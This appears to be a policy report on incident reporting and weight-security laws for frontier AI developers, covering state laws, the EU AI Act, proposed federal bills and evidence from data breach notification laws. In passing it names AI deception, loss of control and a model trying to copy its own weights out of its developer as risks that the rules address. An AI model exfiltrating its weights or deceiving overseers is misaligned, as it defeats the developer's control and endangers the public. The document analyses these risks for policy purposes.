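Reports also arrive late. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach, and the EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, found that late reports remain a systemic problem despite these deadlines. One cause is that investigators' findings don't match the information the legal form requires. For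 example, the form requires "reasons the event qualifies", which an engineer who has just found a suspicious login does not yet know.

Finally, the recipient may be unable to use the report. A state emergency office has people who understand floods and fires, but it would need others who understand sandboxes and model training. It may also lack permission to share the information. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, and these assessments are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

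Europe has relied on reports to authorities for longer, but Porcedda concluded that the EU's breach reporting rules may not be producing enough mutual learning about how security measures work. Porcedda compared the rules with the European Commission's own goals for them, and a lack of data hampered the analysis. If a researcher studying the system can't get the data, security engineers at other companies probably can't either.

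### Fixing the rules, and what the fixes would cost

Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting trigger on how much an event would change what officials or the public understand about the risks. This would cover unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model would count even if no one was hurt. A developer would still have to report deception or loss of control, but an incident could qualify without either. Arnold and Llerena would require a short report under this broad trigger and keep narrow triggers like today's for longer, more burdensome disclosures.

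They also want an agency with the power to adjust the list. One aim is to collect surprising information, so some kinds of event should come off the list once people understand them well. This sensibly addresses the worry that reporting duties only ever grow.

To get better reports, they would let officials specify by regulation what reports must contain and investigate afterwards. Officials often won't know which questions matter until something has gone wrong, so a reporting form can't replace the power to investigate.

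To limit the burden of reporting, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and write the full report afterward. Less urgent matters could go in regular reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has argued that a regular schedule also removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a product launch. Arnold and Llerena think even incidents like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. That seems right for the full analysis but more doubtful for the first notice, because other companies might have wanted to check whether the same models had reached them.

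Officials should pass reports to people who can act on them, including governors, legislatures, the federal government and companies with the same weakness. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with other countries, so the United States could receive some of what Europe learns.

One objection is that a broad trigger produces too many reports. In *More Than a Suspect*, Bisogni and Asghari (2020) note that the Dutch data protection authority received 20,881 breach reports in 2018, while a leading US database recorded 1,244 breaches nationwide. They attribute the difference to European companies reporting out of caution, since fines for not reporting can be large and the authorities do not publish the reports. At 57 reports a day, officials may struggle to find the important ones. There are far fewer frontier developers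 than Dutch companies, but each runs enormous numbers of AI agents, and many minor oddities could fit a definition like "unexpected". Letting companies aggregate reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would help.

Cost is a weaker objection, since large developers can afford to write a few pages and a short first notice takes little time.

The hardest objection to answer is that confidential reports could leak. A government file describing unfixed weaknesses at every frontier developer would be worth stealing. Arnold and Llerena want both clear confidentiality rules and much wider sharing, but these aims conflict because every extra reader could leak the file. Officials can reduce the conflict by leaving out the hacked company's name when they warn others to check a particular version of a tool.

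### Why a company would report at all

Better forms and better-staffed agencies don't help if a company doesn't report its breaches. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a mathematical model of a company's decision whether to report. In the model, two identical companies have connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other, and an authority uses the reports it receives to help limit the spread.

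Consider a company that has discovered a breach. If it reports, it pays a disclosure cost *D*, which includes paperwork and any damage to its reputation. If it stays quiet, it avoids that cost unless an auditor arrives, which happens with probability *a*. The auditor always finds the breach, and the company then pays both *D* and a fine *F*. Reporting is at least as cheap as silence when

*D* ≤ *a* × (*D* + *F*), or equivalently *a* ≥ *D* / (*D* + *F*).

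Without audits, *a* is zero, and a company never reports if disclosure costs it anything, however large the fine, because nobody catches it. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the chance of an audit must be at least 50% for the company to report. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. The government would have to audit 40,000 of them in each period, which is hardly practical.

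Larger fines would reduce the number of audits needed, but they would also fall on some honest companies, because an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss one breach in five, based on a 1999 test in which the best detection systems caught only about 80% of attacks. Heavy fines could also push companies to spend more on security than the protection is worth to society.

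Laube and Böhme's model predicts that compulsory reporting to an authority helps most when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure costs little, companies detect most of their breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They say that optimistic assumptions about the authority lack empirical support.

Audits also give companies a reason to look for breaches, because a company can be fined for one it failed to detect. Without audits, companies gain by not noticing breaches. In a related model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds that companies with a duty to share information spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although enforcement can shift the balance towards prevention.

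The number of audits is much less of a problem in AI, because officials could audit every frontier developer every year. The size of the fines is a bigger problem. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost contracts, and that getting caught hiding it would cost the same contracts plus a fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting would be cheaper only if the developer expected at least a 98% chance of getting caught (50 divided by 51). Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a 30-day delay could bring a $30 million fine, which would lower that threshold to about 63%.

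Keeping reports confidential encourages developers to report, much as a larger fine would, because it lowers the cost of disclosure. If confidentiality cut that cost to $1 million, a 50% chance of getting caught would be enough to make reporting worthwhile, even in California. This incentive is the best argument for keeping reports out of public records.

But the auditor in the model is unrealistically good at finding hidden breaches. A yearly audit of a developer's safety framework could easily miss one. Whistleblowers may catch more, and the model's *a* can stand for any way officials find out. Some managers will also report because the law requires it, even when the model predicts that they won't.

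### The effect on identity theft

Data breach laws began by requiring companies to send letters to the people affected. Legislators wanted to reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's personal details to borrow money, claim benefits or get medical care in their name. Researchers cannot test the laws just by counting breaches, because mandatory disclosure increases the number of known breaches. Most studies therefore use victims' identity theft complaints, which the FTC collects.

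The basic method is to compare changes in states with and without a law. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* gives a simple example using two states. Between 2006 and 2007, complaints in Colorado, which had adopted a law, fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had none, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented eight complaints per 100,000 people. The two trends could easily differ for some other reason, so serious studies use many states over many years.

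*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, covers all 50 states from 2002 to 2009 in six-month periods, giving 800 observations. It controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time. It also controls for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws that made it easier to check or freeze a credit record.

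Romanosky and colleagues' estimate grew over time. An early version, which used data up to 2007, put the reduction at about 2%, as Schneier reported. A later manuscript with data up to 2009 gives 5.7%, with an uncertainty range of 1.7% to 9.8%, and the version published in 2011 gives 6.1%. When they measured complaints per 100,000 people instead of the proportional change in complaints, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. They also found some signs that the effect was short-lived, with a clear fall about a year after adoption but no clear fall at six months or after 18 months.

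Bisogni and Asghari extended the period to 2005–2017 and used a Bayesian model, which lets states differ but assumes they have something in common. They estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 2.5%, give or take 3 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Greenwood and Vaaler, whose work Kesari discusses, found no effect on breaches or identity theft.

Data breach laws can reduce identity theft from breaches by a larger percentage than they reduce identity theft overall, because most identity theft does not start with a company's data breach. Thieves also steal wallets and post, or know their victims. In one survey that Bisogni and Asghari cite, victims who knew the source blamed data breaches in only 11% of cases. If the laws affected only those cases, a 2.5% overall reduction would mean about 23% less identity theft from breaches. That figure is probably too high,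 because the overall reduction may be zero and the 11% excludes victims who did not know how the thief got their details. In another survey, these people were more than half of all victims.

Breach notification letters and news stories may also make people more likely to notice and report identity theft. This would bias the results in the other direction, making the laws look less effective than they are. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers from each state, and their result held up.

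Overall, basic data breach laws probably reduced identity theft by a few per cent, which is worthwhile for rules that cost little. Romanosky and colleagues estimated the saving at about $87 million, using an average theft of $6,383, though victims bore only a small part of that.

### Which provisions made a difference

State laws differ in who must receive notice, how quickly, and what companies may leave out. Kesari used these differences to estimate the effect of each provision over about 20 years. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the average matched the adopting state's identity theft record before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the change.

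| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected people (the basic law) | −5.6% | −4.5 |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% | −10.7 |
| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | −10.4 |
| Set a fixed time limit | −9.3% | −7.9 |
| Let victims sue | −3.4% | −3.7 |
| Cover encrypted data if the thief may also have the key | −11.5% | −15.7 |
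| Allow no exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% | +5.2 |

The finding about regulators matters most for AI, because the new state laws require reports to officials. Kesari cannot say exactly why telling a regulator helps. One plausible reason is that a state attorney general can do things a customer can't, such as obtaining a court order or suing. In 2018 attorneys general across the country reached a $148 million settlement with Uber over a data breach. Credit reporting agencies also have more expertise than the average customer and can offer to freeze people's credit records.

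The last row suggests, surprisingly, that more disclosure made things worse. Most states let a company skip the letters if it investigates and concludes that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. States without this exemption had about 5% more identity theft reports than expected. Extra letters probably don't cause identity theft directly. Kesari suggests that the exemption gives companies a reason to build systems for investigating breaches and to limit the harm a breach could do. Another possibility is that people who get too many letters stop reading them. Romanosky and colleagues also found that stricter laws, including those with a lower threshold for disclosure, did no better than weaker ones.

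Encryption exemptions show how a reporting rule can act like a security rule. Most states don't require notice if a thief took only encrypted data, so a company can avoid the embarrassment of notifying people by encrypting its records beforehand. However, many laws did not say whether the exemption still applied if the thief also took the key, which makes the encryption useless. A company could have used this loophole to keep quiet. States that closed it had the largest fall in identity theft reports. The California legislators who did so expected the change to work more by getting companies to adopt encryption than by producing extra notification letters.

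These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Kesari's table of results gives no margins of error. The comparison states matched the real ones least well on average for the time-limit provision, so that estimate is less reliable. Kesari also left out California's original law because there were too few years of data before it. Sullivan and Maniff, using a different statistical method and data up to 2015, found that time limits, encryption rules and exemptions for low-risk breaches were each associated with more identity theft. Kesari found the opposite for all three. Both studies found that notifying regulators and credit agencies reduced identity theft, so that is the safest conclusion.

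### Did companies become more careful?

Breach letters help people protect themselves only if they act on them, and most people don't. After the data broker ChoicePoint had to notify 163,000 people of a breach, fewer than 10% accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, as Romanosky and colleagues note. In a survey they cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach letter. Kesari suggests enrolling people in protection automatically and letting them opt out, so that protection would depend less on people reading their letters.

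Deterrence is also weaker than its supporters hoped. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the usual theory, in which customers stop buying from a breached company and the fear of lost revenue makes companies invest in security. But the financial penalty often looks small. One study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found a 0.6% fall in share price on the day of disclosure, which soon faded. Another, cited by Laube and Böhme, found a 2.1% loss over two days. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

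Schneier thinks disclosure shamed companies less as breaches became routine. ChoicePoint's disclosure in 2005 was big news, its share price fell sharply, and it improved its security. Then LexisNexis exposed the data of 300,000 people and Citigroup lost the data of 3.9 million. Soon such breaches were hardly news, and the remaining cost of disclosing one was mostly the postage for notifying people.

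*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that companies in states with stricter laws, and those at higher risk of a breach, increased their cyber-related investment after the laws passed, while others did not. This fits the idea that reporting rules mainly change the behavior of companies that already have reason to worry. Frontier AI developers should be in that group, because governments might want to steal their model weights.

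Bisogni and Asghari found that known breaches rose by about 28%, give or take 12 points, where the state attorney general published companies' notices. They found no clear further fall in identity theft, which they read as good news because it suggests that companies were already notifying customers without the extra publicity. The result could equally mean that publicity did little to prevent breaches. None of these studies measures learning directly, so there is least evidence for what may be the most important way that reporting reduces harm from AI.

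### What carries over to AI developers

The most useful finding for AI is that notifying someone with the expertise and power to act helps. The AI reporting rules send reports to officials, but the benefit probably depends on whether those officials have powers like an attorney general's. On that measure, New York and Illinois are better placed than California.

The rise in identity theft where states allowed no low-risk exemption is a weak argument against Arnold and Llerena's broad trigger, because those laws governed letters to ordinary people. An official whose job is to read reports can set aside the unimportant ones. Some breach laws already make this distinction by requiring companies to tell the attorney general about an investigation even when they don't have to tell customers. A broad duty to tell officials and a narrower duty to warn the public would suit AI incidents too.

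Other lessons from data breach laws apply poorly to stolen AI models. People notified of a data breach can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. They can take no similar step against a stolen model, and nobody knows at the time of the theft whom it might eventually harm, so a warning about stolen weights is useful mainly to governments and security teams.

Researchers will also find it much harder to measure the effect of AI reporting rules than that of breach laws. Breach studies could compare dozens of states because many hospitals, schools and small businesses operate in only one state. California, New York and Illinois regulate the same few developers, and a developer that improves its security for one state improves it everywhere, so researchers have no comparison group.

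Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose frontier developers had two a year between them, and a reporting rule reduced that rate by 6%, about as much as the published estimate for breach laws. Researchers would need more than a thousand years of records from before the rule, and as many from after it, to distinguish the change from chance. If the rule halved the rate, they would still need about 12 years on each side, and both the models and the rule would change in that time.

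There is also no steady supply of data like the FTC's identity theft complaints. A victim of identity theft eventually gets a bill they don't recognize and complains, but a company attacked by hackers using a stolen model may never learn that a model was involved.

One alternative is to measure precautions instead of harm. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, collected data on when 213,810 companies updated their web server software and applied security patches, before and after California's law, to compare companies the law covered with companies it didn't. Researchers could do something similar in AI by tracking how many employees can copy a developer's weights, or how quickly the developer fixes known flaws. They would need the developers' cooperation or a law requiring the data, because outsiders can't see these things. Data on near misses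 would help too, since near misses are more common than disasters.

Reporting may work better in some respects for AI than it did for personal data. A regulator can pass a warning to every frontier developer in a morning. A theft of frontier weights would also be front-page news, so the fatigue that Schneier describes is much less likely. But the state laws keep reports confidential, which weakens that advantage.

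Even for data breaches, the field with the best evidence, disclosure alone had modest results. The law review essay *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* concludes that disclosure rules should be part of broader cybersecurity regulation. Kesari also favours incentives tied to particular practices, because an encryption provision gives a company a specific step to take, while the threat of bad publicity does not.

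## What security laws require of developers

Security laws for frontier developers differ mainly in who decides how much security is enough. Most don't name a specific step, unlike the encryption provisions in data breach laws. California and New York let each developer choose its precautions and then require it to follow them. Illinois will also require an auditor. The EU requires "adequate" security, and a bill in Congress would have federal officials write minimum requirements.

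### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" the practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (quoted in Kodama and Chen). The word "approaches" sets no standard, so a developer that described strict protections and one that described only a password-protected shared folder could both meet the duty to publish.

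The words "comply with" make the promise enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that never publishes a framework, up to $1 million per violation. How much this helps depends on what the developer promised. It is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had broken a promise of "industry-leading protection" for its weights. But if a company promises that no more than 40 named engineers can read them, each using a hardware key, and then lets in 200 people, the Attorney General can prove the violation from the access log.

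The second company can also change its promise. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. California has a similar provision. A company that wants to let in 200 engineers can therefore lawfully do so by publishing a weaker promise and its reason. Customers or journalists might object, but officials in these states could not block the change.

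Someone also has to notice and report a broken promise, and in California that could be almost any employee. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers staff who assess or manage risk, but Kodama and Chen point out that an older California labour law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of a statute. An engineer who saw 200 names in the access log could report that to a government agency. Large developers must also give risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation.

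New York's RAISE Act works much like California's law. Kodama and Chen compared the two laws in January 2026 and found that New York required more detailed frameworks. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments two months later. The extra detail matters because a detailed promise is easier to enforce than a general one.

### What the wording leaves out

"Modification or transfer" covers tampering with the weights and copying them, but it does not obviously cover using the model without permission. The group that reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor used the model to build websites, and nothing in the reports suggests that it copied or altered the weights. Such unauthorized use could happen even if a developer followed its published weight-security plan exactly.

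The laws' reporting provisions are broader on this point. They define a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights as well as altering or copying them, although in the three states an event counts only if someone is also hurt. A developer may therefore have to report a kind of event that its security plan did not have to address.

"Unreleased" is ambiguous too. If millions of people can use a model over the internet while its weights stay secret, lawyers could dispute whether it has been released. The sensible reading is that the weights are still unreleased. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

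A larger gap is that these clauses protect the model from outsiders but don't stop it from harming them. None of them requires a developer to isolate the machines on which it tests hacking ability. Illinois frameworks must cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, which might lead a developer to describe its sandbox. But the Hugging Face breach fell far below the legal threshold for a catastrophe, so a framework written to that threshold might not cover such incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the breach by seeking to add containment language to the bill (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, August 2026).

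### Adding an auditor

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of its law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start in January 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

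The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also cover the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

At the company that promised a limit of 40 engineers, an auditor could compare the access list with the staff list, look at a sample of log entries and try to log in without a hardware key. At the company that promised "industry-leading protection", there is much less to check. The auditor could describe the company's security but would have no legal standard for calling it too weak. Illinois therefore requires developers to do whatever they have promised about theft, tampering and unauthorised access, and the audit makes it harder for them to break those promises unnoticed.

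The developer chooses its auditor and can switch the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has an incentive to be lenient. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove that incentive.

The second limit is redaction. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. By Morrison Foerster's account, the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. It is sensible to hide security weaknesses from the public, since thieves could exploit them, but harder to justify hiding them from the state, because the redactions will probably remove the details an official would most want to see.

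### Europe's minimum

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement differs in kind from those in the state laws. A developer that wrote a weak plan and followed it perfectly would comply in California but could still break the law in Europe. Article 55 also covers data centres, as part of the physical infrastructure, while the state laws do not name them.

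"Adequate" is vague by itself, but the Code of Practice partly clarifies it. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to "define a goal" that names the attackers they intend to keep out, and then to "implement appropriate security mitigations" to meet that goal. This may mean stricter measures as a model nears completion.

The signatory writes its own security goal, but the Code requires that goal to cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a government. Insiders include the model itself, if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company. A signatory that let 2,000 employees copy its weights would struggle to call that appropriate protection against insiders, whatever goal it had published.

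The Code's minimum list of threat actors leaves out government hackers, but a developer's security goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", judged by the current and expected capabilities of its models. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in other people's software would have trouble arguing that no government would want to steal it. However, the developer makes that judgement first, and officials may take a long time to dispute it. RAND's scale of five security levels, which rates a developer by the strongest attacker it can keep out, would make goals easier to compare between companies.

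The Commission's guidelines use the Code as a benchmark even for companies that have not signed it, such as Meta. The guidelines suggest that such a company do a gap analysis, which compares its measures with the Code's one by one. They also warn that the company may get more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it complies.

Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, but the Commission was not due to start enforcing the rules until August 2026, so in the first year a signatory with poor security risked criticism more than a fine.

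### Minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill, copies the verbs in California's law and would also require frameworks to cover the security of weights. Within 180 days of enactment, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks that cover every required subject, including weight security, and then review those requirements at least once a year.

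The phrase "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" is unclear. It might mean requirements for the document, such as a rule that it must state how many people can copy the weights. Or it might mean much stronger requirements for the security itself, such as a rule that no more than 50 people can copy them.

The drafting also leaves unclear whether a developer can be penalized for a framework that falls short of the minimum requirements. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that frameworks must conform to those minimums. But in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the section that creates the duty to have a framework lists what it must contain without mentioning the minimums, and the penalties apply to violations of that section. A court might well read the section and the minimums together, but adding one sentence would settle the question.

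The FRONTIER Act would also change which companies have to protect their weights. The state laws put the framework duty on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act would instead cover developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. This would include a heavily funded company with few customers, which the state laws do not cover. A laboratory that sold nothing would still be exempt, even if its weights were worth stealing.

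The bill requires a yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework, as Illinois does, but deals more directly with the risk of theft through the auditor. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the work to happen on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable as long as developers don't use them to prevent a thorough audit.

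### Assessors who judge whether security is good enough

For the largest companies, the FRONTIER Act would add a second outside reviewer, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, again over 36 months. The auditor would check whether the company did what it promised, while the licensed organisation would check whether the promises were good enough.

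The assessor would work continuously and report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it reported on 1 March that too many contractors could access the weights, the developer would have until 15 March to describe what it had done or intended to do. The assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report. Officials could ask for the unredacted version, which would give them more information than Illinois gets.

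Nothing in this sequence requires the developer to make the fix. It must answer the assessor and must not mislead the Under Secretary, but it would seem to comply with the text if it honestly answered, "we disagree and will change nothing." The federal government's main remedy would then be an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, which requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. An excess of contractors probably wouldn't meet that test. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-assessor idea, praised the bill but asked for tools that would let the government push companies to close gaps early. This criticism carries some weight because Fathom is the design's main advocate.

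Emergency orders could work as strict security rules, because the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce base a restriction on whether specified safeguards or security measures are present. An order could, for example, forbid a developer from using a model internally until it had isolated its test machines. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per day. Apart from these orders, the bill mostly requires companies to disclose and explain. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

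The assessor's standard also lets developers skip precautions that are worth their cost. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose that an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will steal it and cause $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a $5 million improvement in security would halve the risk. A better test would be whether the developer had taken the precautions that were worth their cost. The Under Secretary could perhaps move towards this test through the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill also calls for.

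The assessors may also do a poor job, because the developer picks from competing organisations, which creates the same temptation as in Illinois. The bill tries to counter this by requiring assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and by having the Under Secretary revoke their licences if models they verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. An assessor that had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix would keep its licence, which is a good incentive to report problems. The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would accept the job if one mistake could bring billions in claims, but with this protection, the threat of losing the licence has to provide nearly all the incentive to assess models carefully.

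There may not be enough assessors at first. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that another proposed federal framework required third-party audits using methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist, and that it covered years of work in single sentences. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year. But if no one qualifies for a licence, the duty never starts. The ordinary yearly audit has no such condition, and its first deadline is the same as the deadline for publishing the framework being audited, so an auditor might have to check compliance with a document published only a day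 earlier.

### The November revision

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The bill's biggest known change concerns state law. The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and its summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revision would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

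*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version of the bill would also expand incident reporting duties. Developers would face extra disclosure requirements and audits over recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors with little human work. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

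The change to state law would matter most for security if a state set its own firm minimum. Under the July version, such a law would risk being struck down wherever it looked like an audit or transparency rule. Under the revision, a stricter state could act first, and the federal rule would apply elsewhere. Trade groups want a single national rulebook instead. The revision had no full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is too early to know whether it settles what the minimum requirements can include. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

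### Shutdown powers and tests before release

Two other House bills would require specific steps. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. This is narrower than "adequate security" but much easier to check, since an official can ask the company to demonstrate it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

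The bill does not cover internal models, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. A duty to keep a working off switch would be at least as useful for models still in testing as for released ones, because developers know least about how models behave at that stage.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a government review before developers deploy certain models. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would also see information about training, safety tests and release plans. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension,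 to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

This bill is the strictest of the proposals for a model about to go on sale. It is especially useful when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because publication cannot be undone. It does much less to prevent theft, since a thief can take the weights months before the review starts. If the NSA missed its review deadline, the bill would let the developer go ahead. That stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but the rule could have little effect if the agency is understaffed.

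Current federal policy relies on voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can decline, or take part and ignore what the testers find. Gottheimer argues for mandatory testing because voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and because private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. The second argument also counts against the FRONTIER Act, whose assessors would be private organisations.

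### What one large developer would have to do

A hypothetical developer earned $6 billion last year and spent $20 billion on AI development over three years. It has signed the EU's Code, sells its models everywhere, and keeps its weights secret. The table treats each bill as if it were law.

| Rule | What it must do | What it must show | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Write a security plan for its weights and follow it | The plan, on its website | The security it chose |
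| Illinois, from 2028 | The same, and hire an auditor every year | Also a redacted audit report | Also the auditor and a share of the state agency's costs |
| EU Act and Code | Set a security goal that covers outsiders and insiders, and meet it | Its goal and measures, to the AI Office | Whatever security meets the goal |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier (bill) | Write a plan that meets federal minimums, follow it and hire an auditor every year | The plan, a redacted audit report and a registration | The auditor, a registration fee and any extra security |
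| FRONTIER Act, very large tier (bill) | Also hire a licensed assessor and answer its findings | Also an assessment at least every six months | Also the assessor |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Submit each new model to the NSA and generally follow its recommendations | The model, its training and its test results | A wait of 30 to 60 days |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |

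The fees in the last column are probably small for a company of this size. Illinois divides its agency's administrative costs among the developers. If those costs came to $5 million a year and five developers split them evenly, each would pay $1 million. Auditors and assessors would cost more, but their bills seem unlikely to reach even 1% of revenue, or $60 million.

Maximum fines vary more. Suppose the company promised to limit access to 40 engineers but let in 200 for a year without disclosing it. In California, the penalty would be at most $1 million if the court counted one violation, or about 0.02% of annual revenue. In Europe, if officials found the company's security inadequate, the fine could reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $180 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count separately, so the year could bring a penalty of up to $365 million. Actual penalties would probably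 be lower, but only the European and FRONTIER Act maximums are comparable to the cost of good security.

The largest cost might be the delay while the NSA reviews the model. If the new model would have brought in an extra $10 million a day, a 30-day review would delay $300 million in sales, and a 60-day review $600 million. The developer would make some of those sales later but might lose the rest to a rival. It therefore has a strong reason to submit its model early and fix problems before the review begins. For the same reason, companies are likely to fight a compulsory review harder than an audit.

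## How required security reduces harm, and what it has achieved in other industries

The AI security laws are too new to have a track record, but governments and industry bodies have required security measures in cars, hospitals, shops and power stations for decades. Such requirements reduce harm in five steps: someone writes a standard, companies adopt it, someone checks that they have, officials punish those that have not, and attackers lose easy ways in. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a good standard may achieve little if nobody checks compliance.

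### A requirement that worked

In 1995 the European Union required carmakers to fit an engine immobiliser in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key, which prevents hot-wiring, then a common way to steal cars. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. In the United States, which had no such rule, the share grew slowly.

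In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) measured the effect of this sudden change. They could compare thefts of cars made before and after it because the rule applied by year of manufacture, whether or not thieves were likely to want the car. They estimate that immobilizers cut Dutch car theft by about half on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Preventing each theft cost about €1,500, a fraction of the benefit to society. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* also reports a marked fall in crime from better vehicle security, though not from every measure.

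The steps were unusually easy in this case. The standard described one device that blocked one common method of theft. Carmakers built it in, so owners didn't have to remember to use it, and anyone could check whether a car had it. Thieves then had to steal the key or tow the car away. They took about ten years to find a way to reprogram the car's electronics, and that method required preparation and technical knowledge.

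Government hackers have plenty of both. An AI developer's network also has many more ways in than a car.

### Standards that are out of date or incomplete

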